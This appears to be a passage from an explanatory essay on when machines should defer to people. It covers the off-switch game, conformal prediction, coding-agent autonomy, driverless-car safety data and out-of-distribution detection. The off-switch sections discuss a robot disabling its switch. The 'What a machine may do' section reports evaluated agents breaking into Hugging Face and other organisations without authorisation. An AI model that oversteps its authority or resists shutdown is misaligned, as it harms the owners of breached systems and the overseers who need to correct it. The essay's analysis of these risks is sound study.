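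The 85% comes from a counting argument. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, the shortfall of its correct action is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the 341 smallest is 341/401, or just over 85%. A poor model will have larger shortfalls, so the robot will keep more options and ask more often, but the correct action is just as likely to be among them.

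That chance is an average over possible sets of examples. Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold slightly so that, with 99% probability over the choice of examples, the robot will complete at least the chosen share of new tasks. This guarantee assumes that:

- the examples and the new scenarios are independent draws from the same distribution;
- the person chooses the correct action if it is among the options, supplies it if the correct option is "not listed here", and otherwise stops the robot;
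- the text given to the model fully describes the relevant objects;
- the robot can carry out the action.

The basic proof also assumes that each step has only one correct option, but the researchers extend it to tasks with several acceptable ones. For multi-step tasks, they calibrate on whole sequences, because each action affects what the robot sees next.

They tested the method on real robots with deliberately ambiguous tasks. The targets were 85% in the kitchen and 75% for sorting toy food by a simulated person's tastes.

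| Test | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, conformal prediction | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting food, conformal prediction | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |

The plans met both targets. In the kitchen, however, the robot completed only 76% of tasks, probably because it could not always carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that it can. The robot also often needed help. A simpler method with the same rate of correct plans in the kitchen asked for help in 81% of trials, so conformal prediction avoided only a minority of the questions. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the share of correct plans stayed at 87% but the rate of requests for help rose to 86%.

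The guarantee also holds only on average across scenarios, so a robot that succeeds in 85% of tasks could still put every metal bowl in the microwave if metal bowls are rare enough.

### Assistance games and the off switch

A machine may be uncertain about what the person wants as well as about facts. In an *assistance game*, the person and the machine share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but the machine does not know these preferences and has to learn about them from what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to study whether a machine would let somebody switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, usually has a reason to prevent this, because it cannot achieve the goal when it is off.

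In their game, the robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off, which is worth 0. Take an invented case in which the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The value of acting at once is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

A perfect judge allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Now suppose the judge errs 30% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3, so waiting is worth

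0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 4.2 − 1.2 = 3.

Deferring is still better than acting in this case. If the judge errs at rate e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e and acting is worth 2, so deferring is better only when the judge errs less than 40% of the time. If asking reduces the value of deferring by 1, the limit falls to 30%.

The 40% limit is also the probability that acting would be a mistake. More generally, when gains and losses are equal in size and the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, deferring is better than acting only while e is less than 1 − p. This is Mozannar and Sontag's rule without a penalty for asking, although the two groups started from different problems.

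Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfect judge, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. With a fallible judge, whether waiting is best depends on how uncertain the robot is and how often the person errs. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and a toddler would be a poor judge of its driving. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the result that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows her to be irrational.

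Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an overconfident machine is difficult to correct, while an underconfident one is ineffective because it cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. Engineers therefore cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In their model, the robot creates most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. They also note that the robot in their game learns about the person's preferences only from her decision. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

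### When coding agents ask

Language-model agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, now constantly have to choose whether to act alone or ask a person. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to an agent that repeatedly chooses between "play" (acting by itself) and "ask". In the original game, the incentive to defer comes from uncertainty that the designers build in, but in this version it comes from the rewards the agent has learned. Whether an agent asks at the right moments therefore depends on its training, and researchers have to observe the agent to find out.

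Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives evidence from everyday use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic thinks this suggests that the agent is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that it "may not be stopping at the right moments" and may ask unnecessary questions.

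That warning matters because a higher rate of questions does not show that the agent asks the right ones. Suppose 20 of 100 complex tasks will go wrong unless the agent asks. An agent that asks about those 20 and one that asks about 20 of the other tasks have the same rate of questions, but only the first prevents any failures. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what would have happened without each question and how many failures a question could have prevented.

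The reasons for stopping give a partial answer. In 35% of cases, the agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and in 13% to clarify a vague request. Horvitz had questions like these in mind. In another 12%, it needed a password or other access, so it would have had to stop however confident it was. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Perhaps the agent should have asked in some of these cases.

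New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approval with monitoring, although they may also have been working on harder tasks. The developer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe.

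This is a company's study of its own product, and Claude classified the sessions. The data end in early 2026, and most concern programming, where users can check the result by running the code. They show that a widely used agent varies how often it asks with the difficulty of the task, but not that it asks when a person would do better.

### Misplaced confidence and fallible judges

Critics of deferral can object that the machine itself determines whether a person reviews a case. In the earlier example, the machine had a 0.20 probability of error and the penalty for deferring was 0.15. If the machine wrongly estimates this probability as 0.05, it will decide the case itself. The person who could have corrected it never sees the case, so the mistake may go unnoticed.

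Conformal prediction answers part of this objection because it doesn't rely on the model's own confidence. But its guarantee holds only while new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, and a machine's confidence is often misleading when they don't. Designers can also have people check a random sample of the cases the machine decides alone. If the machine's confidence implies a 5% error rate, people who check 200 of its decisions should find about 10 mistakes. If they find 40, its confidence is far too high. Such checks can reveal a general fault, but they come too late for most of the people affected by the mistakes.

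The person may also be a worse judge than the machine's designers assumed. Defenders of learning to defer can reply that their method accounts for human error, whereas Uber's one-second pause in Tempe did not depend on whether the operator was watching the road. A system that tracked her gaze would have estimated a very high probability of human error while she was looking down. Under the deferral rule, it would then have braked at once, which would probably have reduced the force of the crash.

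This reply depends on a good estimate of the person's error rate on the cases she will receive. A radiologist who misreads 10% of all scans may misread 18% of the difficult ones, which a machine is likely to pass on. With the earlier figures, the expected loss from deferring is then 0.23 instead of 0.15, so the machine should keep the scan. Her error rate may also change once the machine takes over the routine work, and both her error rate and the penalty for asking are likely to rise as questions accumulate. Mozannar and Sontag let the penalty vary from case to case, but not with the number of questions she has already answered that day.

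A more basic objection is that machines may stop deferring to people as they improve. In the off-switch example, a robot that is 99% certain its action is good should wait only for a judge who errs less than 1% of the time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites an online essay on a related worry, the "problem of fully updated deference", in which a machine that has learned all it can about what people want has nothing more to gain from their corrections.

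Supporters of this view can accept that a machine should act alone when its certainty is justified, because deferring would only add human error. But a machine that is wrongly certain will resist correction when people most need to correct it. Supporters of human command would therefore keep an off switch that works whatever the machine calculates, and accept that people will sometimes use it wrongly.

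## The view that learned machines can act alone

If a machine should stop deferring to people once its certainty is justified, its dependence on them may be temporary. Supporters of this view accept that machines still need help with many things, but they see no permanent barrier to their acting alone. They argue that general learning methods keep overtaking designs built on human knowledge, that current systems can adapt after training, and that people add delay and errors.

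### General methods and human knowledge

The best-known statement of the first argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computing power have proved the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling price of computation. If the amount of computation were fixed, researchers could improve a system mainly by building in what they know, but far more becomes available in slightly more time than a research project takes. For example, if the price halved every two years (an invented rate), the same budget would buy 32 times as much computation after ten years, while the knowledge that an expert wrote into the system would not have grown.

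One of his cases is speech recognition. In the 1970s, some researchers built knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems, but statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation did better. In computer vision, engineers designed detectors for edges and shapes by hand until networks that learned their own features outperformed them.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton extended the argument from designers' knowledge to other people's data and judgement. A system that learns by imitating people will struggle to go beyond what they know. If people also rate its actions before seeing the results, it cannot discover a strategy that the raters do not appreciate. Silver and Sutton therefore want systems to learn mainly from the measured consequences of their actions. They cite AlphaProof, a mathematics program that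 started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more, with software to check each step.

The accident in Tempe partly fits this argument. Uber's engineers wrote the rules that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and delayed the braking. A system that had learned to predict movement from millions of encounters might have avoided both faults.

However, Sutton's lesson is about building capable systems and doesn't settle who should check their decisions once they are in use. His examples also come from tasks where success is easy to measure. Software can check a proof, but a hospital has no instrument to measure whether it was right to continue a patient's treatment against the family's wishes. Silver and Sutton leave people a role, since they expect users to set the goals and say whether they are satisfied.

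### Adapting after training

Lawless's claim that a learned machine is tied to its prepared context fits a system that only sorts images into fixed classes. It fits a language model less well, because the model's input can include instructions, notes and the results of its own earlier actions. In symbols, the output is

y = f_θ(x, c),

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers that training has fixed, x for the case at hand and c for everything else in the input. A change in c can change how the system responds to x, although θ stays the same.

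Suppose a city gives an existing road marking a new meaning. An image classifier will keep applying the old meaning until engineers retrain it, but a system that can read the city's notice may apply the new one the same day. If it stores the notice in a file and consults it on every trip, it has a form of memory. A programming agent working with an undocumented file format can also explore by changing one value, checking the effect, and using the result in its next attempt.

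This is a good reply to the strong form of Lawless's claim. But the system also learned how to use c during training, and that skill may have limits, as it did in the earlier experiment with linear functions. Tests are needed to show how well current systems cope in unfamiliar environments, where a system also has to recognise that it needs the notice.

### Human delay and human error

Even advocates of human–machine teams concede that people may sometimes be too slow. Lawless and colleagues ask what happens if contexts come to change faster than people can process them, "so that at some point AI systems alone must determine context". They mention hypersonic missiles, which leave less time to decide. Even without an emergency, the deferral rule favours letting the machine decide whenever it is less likely to err than the person it could ask.

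The share of crashes involving driver error may overstate how many crashes automated cars would prevent. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, discusses a national survey of crashes. Driver error was the final failure in more than nine out of ten. But the institute estimated that if automated cars only saw better than people and never became incapacitated, they would avoid about a third of the crashes. To avoid the rest, engineers would have to program the cars to put safety first, for example by driving more slowly than an impatient passenger might like.

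### Driverless cars

Driving provides the best evidence for this view, because police records show how often people crash. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several US cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent peer-reviewed paper behind its safety figures, and is the company's own research. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

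Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
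| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo takes its own crashes from reports that federal rules require it to file. For the human figures, its researchers use police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. They also correct for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

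An independent study also found that driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, but the difference was smaller. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a report for the IIHS, used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of the crashes that met it involved Waymo cars in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, who covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years.

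The result depends on the researchers' judgement of each crash, but the gap is wide enough to allow for some error. The figures work out to about 1.3 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4 for human drivers. If the researchers had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its rate would still be 36% lower than the human rate. The institute took the mileage from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily. Other operators do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

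The reduction in crash rate varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, and they may both be right if the cars are better at avoiding crashes that injure people than crashes that only cause damage.

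Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used reports from all US operators to study the types of crashes automated cars have. In the more serious rear-end collisions, other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind about eight times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two are equally common. This suggests that other drivers caused many of the rear-end crashes in Waymo's table, although abrupt braking by a driverless car can also lead to one.

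Jang also found that about half of the driverless cars in reported crashes were empty and so had no passengers to injure. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. They may also explain some of Waymo's advantage in injury crashes overall, but they can't explain why its cars injured so few pedestrians.

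The comparison is also limited in what it covers. Its human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or on the phone, so the cars' advantage over an alert driver may be smaller. Waymo notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company's cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Staff can also advise the cars remotely. The cars are autonomous in the ordinary sense, but not in Lawless's stricter sense of coping with unforeseen situations.

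Waymo's record does not carry over to other systems either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system had 6 of the 14 skills they examined and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests deliberately included difficult situations, but the gap is so large that each system needs to be judged on its own record.

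### A machine that takes over from the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness, become disoriented or fixate on a target. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents many of these crashes. The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death* explains that the system compares the aircraft's position, altitude, bank angle, speed, heading and weight with a stored map of the terrain. When a collision is imminent, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control, steers the aircraft clear and hands control back, according to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*. Defence Blog reports that a conscious pilot can override the system.

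The US Air Force has used the system since 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while *Auto GCAS*, a page by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. One of the pilots saved was a trainee who had fainted under high acceleration, according to Edwards AFB. The laboratory also says that ground collisions cause 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these collisions. Together, these figures imply that it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths, although the 98% figure is an estimate.

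Auto GCAS shows that people will let a machine take control when waiting would be fatal, whereas Uber's one-second pause in Tempe delayed the machine's action. But Auto GCAS gives little support to the argument from general learning, because it is not a learned system. It follows rules that engineers wrote for a single task, using a map of the ground and a clear test of when to act. The engineers could check its behaviour against known terrain in a way that nobody can check a language model's response to every possible request.

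### Longer tasks

Learned systems do much less structured work in software. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and then has AI agents attempt them. It fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *time horizon*. At t = h the agent succeeds half the time. The values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and its later updates.

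| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In January METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the last figure shows only that the model had reached the limit of the test.

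A success rate of one half is also far too low for a machine acting alone. With a horizon of 12 hours and an invented value of 1 for b, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 3 hours, 90% on tasks of 80 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about 7 minutes. Supporters can answer that if b stays the same, each doubling of the horizon also doubles the length of task that the agent completes 99% of the time.

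In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and the company says that no part it measured is fully autonomous and that its own models made the ratings. The figure is therefore a developer's estimate of how much its staff delegate, and it doesn't show that the work would go as well without those people.

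### What a machine may do

The most serious objection to this view comes from events of the same year. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how, in July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later in July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Nobody had authorised the agents to enter any of these systems. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

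Breaking into a company's systems is difficult, so these agents did not lack skill. They failed because they acted without permission. METR's time horizon measures whether an agent can finish a task, not whether it can judge what its instructions allow. An agent that uses a password it finds by chance may complete more tasks than one that stops to ask, and so score higher on a test that measures only completion.

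Permission is also harder to observe than most facts. The same command may be routine on a company's own server and a crime on somebody else's, though the agent sees nearly the same text in both cases. Whether the command is allowed depends on who owns the machine, what the user agreed to and what the user had the right to agree to. Rare errors also add up. An agent that carries out 10,000 tasks a day and stays within its authority in 99.9% of them will exceed it about ten times a day.

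Supporters of this view can reply that machines may learn judgement about authority as they learn anything else. New employees learn from instructions, corrections and colleagues' reactions which files they may open and which decisions need a manager's signature. Developers could train agents on many cases in which the right action is to stop or ask, and penalise them for overstepping even when they complete the task. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system could similarly revise its goals when people show concern about what it is doing.

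They also acknowledge that agents acting over long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, which makes learning by trial and error harder to defend. A manager can usually catch a new employee's mistakes because they are few and slow, but an agent may repeat a mistake across many systems before anyone notices. Developers can let agents make such mistakes in a sealed copy of the real world, but in the Hugging Face case the evaluation failed to contain them. To show that the training works, developers would have to publish the number of tasks in which an agent could have exceeded its authority and the number in which it did, much as Waymo publishes its mileage.

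## Can a learned machine tell that its situation has changed?

A machine that should stop or defer to people at the limits of its authority or competence has to recognise when it has reached them. Lawless writes in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* that a change of context "may not be detectable by machine learning alone". Whether he is right depends on what has changed and what the machine can observe.

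### What many cases reveal that one does not

A learned machine may meet new kinds of input, familiar inputs in different proportions, or familiar inputs whose right answers have changed.

A change in how common each kind of case is can make a detector unreliable even though no single case looks odd. Suppose a detector reads scans for a disease. It flags 90% of the patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Half the patients at a specialist clinic have the disease, but only 5% of those in a screening programme do. The last column shows a different fault, which might occur if the clinic's scanner deteriorated.

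| Per 1,000 patients | Clinic | Screening | Clinic, sensitivity down to 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 45 | 90 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 32% | 64% |
| Share of patients flagged | 50% | 14% | 14% |
| Cleared patients who have the disease | 50 of 500 | 5 of 860 | 410 of 860 |

In the screening programme, about two alarms in three are false, although the detector treats each scan exactly as it did before. Software that counts alarms would soon notice the move. Among 100 clinic patients it should see about 50 alarms, with a standard deviation of 5, so a count of 14 is far too low to be chance. It can also estimate the new share of patients with the disease. If a is the share flagged, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, that share is

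(a − 1 + c) / (s + c − 1) = (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 5%.

This estimate assumes that the sensitivity and specificity are still 90%. With the faulty scanner the alarm rate is also 14%, so the formula would again give 5%, although half the patients are ill and the detector misses most of them. The count shows that something has changed but not the cause. To find the cause, someone has to examine a few patients the detector cleared. Among 20 of them, about 10 would have the disease if the scanner were at fault, and probably none would in the screening programme.

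A change is hardest to detect when only the right answers change. Suppose new research shows that doctors should treat some patients whose scans used to mean "no treatment". The scans and the detector's outputs look the same as before. A monitoring program that receives only scans and outputs cannot detect the change, however sophisticated it is, because its data have the same distribution before and after. If it raises a false warning on 1% of ordinary days, it will also raise a warning on 1% of the days after the change.

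The errors become visible when outcomes arrive. If the detector's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the first 50 outcomes should include about 15 errors instead of 5. But if it takes five years to learn whether a patient needed treatment, the evidence will also take five years. A system that could read the new research might adapt at once, but its inputs would then have changed too.

### When one input is unfamiliar

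A self-driving car that meets something new on the road has to recognise from one input, or a few, that its training may not apply. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when an algorithm can learn to do it.

The algorithm trains only on familiar examples. In use, an unknown share α of its inputs is unfamiliar, and it should classify the familiar ones correctly and flag the rest. The researchers call this task learnable over a set of possible environments if, in every environment in the set and for every α, the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best rule available to it as the number of training examples grows.

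No useful algorithm can meet this standard in all environments because of overlap, where an input that occurs in the familiar data could equally be something new. In the extreme case, all inputs look alike. An algorithm that accepts everything is then wrong about every unfamiliar input, so its error rate is α, the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. It errs in 10% of cases when α is 0.1 and in 90% when α is 0.9. An algorithm that flags everything has an error rate of 1 − α. The best choice is therefore to accept when α is below one half and to flag when it is above. But the training examples are the same whatever α is, so no number of them can show which choice is right.

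In practice, new situations often look like familiar ones. A system that has learned only about people hailing taxis can find little in an image of a police officer with a raised arm to show that the situation is different.

An algorithm can instead rank inputs from most to least familiar, without deciding about each. The share α then no longer matters, but overlap can still prevent learning, as Fang, Li and colleagues prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extension of the earlier paper. Different kinds of unfamiliar input may overlap with different parts of the familiar data, so the ranking that works best against one kind may be poor against another.

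Even without overlap, learning can fail. Fang and colleagues show that a standard type of neural network can learn in all such environments only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This is because a finite sample leaves gaps between its examples, and unfamiliar inputs may lie in any of them. A digital camera with a fixed number of pixels can produce only finitely many images, but there are so many that the guarantee may require more examples than anyone could collect.

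Detection becomes much easier when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are known to be at least a certain distance apart. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a method for this case. Suppose every unfamiliar image differs from every familiar one by more than 10 units on some scale. Any image within 10 units of a training example must then be familiar, so the algorithm accepts it and flags all others. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar image. It flags many familiar images at first, but fewer as added training examples bring more of them within 10 units.

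Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove one of the earlier conjectures, and suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have convenient properties such as this separation. Fang and colleagues agree on this point. They expect detection to succeed when new images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both subject and style, but say it is an open question whether it can succeed when the images look similar. They advise against expecting any one algorithm to work everywhere.

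These results concern guarantees, so a detector may still do well in a particular place. But its designers have to know something about how new situations will differ from old ones, which they cannot learn from familiar examples alone. A novelty detector might not have helped in Tempe, because mid-block crossings were common there and the software might have rated Herzberg as familiar.

### Correlations, causes and robust machines

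Noticing a change is useful only if the machine can work out what to do next, and for that it may need to know what causes what. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question. Questions of *association* are about what usually goes with what, such as how often patients who took a drug recovered. Questions of *intervention* are about what would happen if someone acted, such as how many patients would recover if doctors gave the drug to all of them. *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

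Records that answer a question about association may mislead about intervention. In this invented example, doctors mostly give a drug to the sicker patients:

| Patients | Took the drug and recovered | Went without and recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill (100) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Mildly ill (100) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All (200) | 58 of 100 (58%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

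Patients who took the drug recovered less often overall, even though the drug helps both severely and mildly ill patients. If the hospital gave it to everyone, 50 severely ill and 90 mildly ill patients would recover, or 70% of the total. If it gave the drug to nobody, 55% would recover. A system that learned only from the bottom row would predict that 58% of treated patients recover, which would be wrong once the hospital treated everyone. A system that modeled how severity affects both treatment and recovery could calculate the 70% figure in advance.

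Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have some such causal knowledge to make good decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment. Each change acts directly on a variable, for example by fixing its value or adding noise, and may occur with some probability. *Regret* is the difference between the agent's expected result and the best possible one. If the regret stays small after every such change, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment. The model is exact for an optimal agent, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

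The proof works by finding the point at which an agent's decision changes. In an invented example, an agent bets on whether a lamp will be on after someone presses a switch. Experimenters force the lamp off in a share q of trials and tell the agent what q is. The agent bets on "on" until q reaches 37.5%, then changes to "off". If it bets well, the two outcomes must be equally likely at that point, so pressing the switch must turn the lamp on in 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 80% of undisturbed trials. Repeating this for other variables and combinations recovers the whole model.

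The theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with changes to every relevant variable and whose decision does not affect the environment. It does not cover changes that introduce entirely new variables. The agent is also told which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes the task easier, so the agent needs at least the same knowledge when it has to identify the change itself. However, the theorem is about responding to a change and does not establish whether the agent can notice one.

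Both sides of the dispute can use the result. It supports Lawless's warning that correlation is not causation. The bottom row of the drug table is as consistent with a harmful drug as with a helpful one, and ten million more records of the same kind would not show which it is. A machine that has only such records cannot be robust, however much computing power it has.

His opponents can reply that the theorem applies to any agent, human or machine. A machine can learn about causes by acting and observing the results, or by reading about experiments that people have done. If it is robust to a wide enough range of changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model, whatever its design. Richens and Everitt also cite an experiment in which a language model trained to predict legal moves in Othello developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation,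 the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data.

A good record in a narrow task is weaker evidence. *General agents contain world models*, a follow-up from 2025, shows that an agent that maximizes only immediate results can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world.

### Games without instructions

Tests with unfamiliar games show how well current systems can learn the rules of a new situation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the ARC Prize Foundation's latest set of such games. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at least six levels. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by trial and error which actions are possible, what they do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. The score depends on how few actions a system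 needs compared with people, so a score of 60% does not mean it solved 60% of the games.

People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. When the test was released in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's model had reached 62.7% on the standard setup and used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model turned what it saw into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

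The same model scored 99.9% on a second setup. The standard setup lets a model keep notes it chooses to write, while the second also preserves its reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the second setup even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored on the standard setup with maximum reasoning. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The ability to adapt therefore belongs to the whole system, including its memory, and the standard-setup score of 62.7% is the one to compare with the 0.50%.

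This is strong evidence that a learned machine is not confined to the situations its trainers prepared, though training may explain part of the gain. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers' models had already seen many puzzles like those in its earlier tests. One model used the correct numbers for those tests' colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned them. Practice on thousands of similar games could also have narrowed the gap between training and test in ARC-AGI-3, even though the scored games are not public.

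The games also leave out the most difficult part of Lawless's problem, which is noticing that a familiar situation has changed. A player starting a game knows that everything about it is new, so it has good reason to explore. The game waits for each move, some games allow moves to be undone, and mistakes hurt nobody. Most changes of context in a hospital or on a road are more like an unannounced rule change in a familiar game. A closer test would let a system master a game, change one rule without notice, and count the moves it makes before revising its plan.

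### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting also tests a model on a world that has changed since its training. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores language models and people on questions about future events and adjusts for the questions' difficulty. It uses the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability a forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

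In the institute's October 2025 update, the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081. These are about the scores a forecaster would get by giving probabilities of 68% and 72%, respectively, to whatever then happened, so the difference was real but not large. The institute projected that models would catch up around late 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, and the 2025 comparison may already be out of date.

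An average score can hide failures at turning points, because most questions are about situations that don't change much. Skilled people can also fail to anticipate a change. Lawless notes that superforecasters expected Britain to vote to remain in the European Union in 2016 and Donald Trump to lose that year's presidential election. Two misses do not show that their probabilities were poor, however.

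### Confidence in unfamiliar territory

A machine that misjudges a new situation can still be safe if its confidence drops. Researchers often measure how closely confidence matches accuracy by *expected calibration error*. They group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is right in 60 of the 100 cases where its confidence was 80%, the gap is 20 percentage points.

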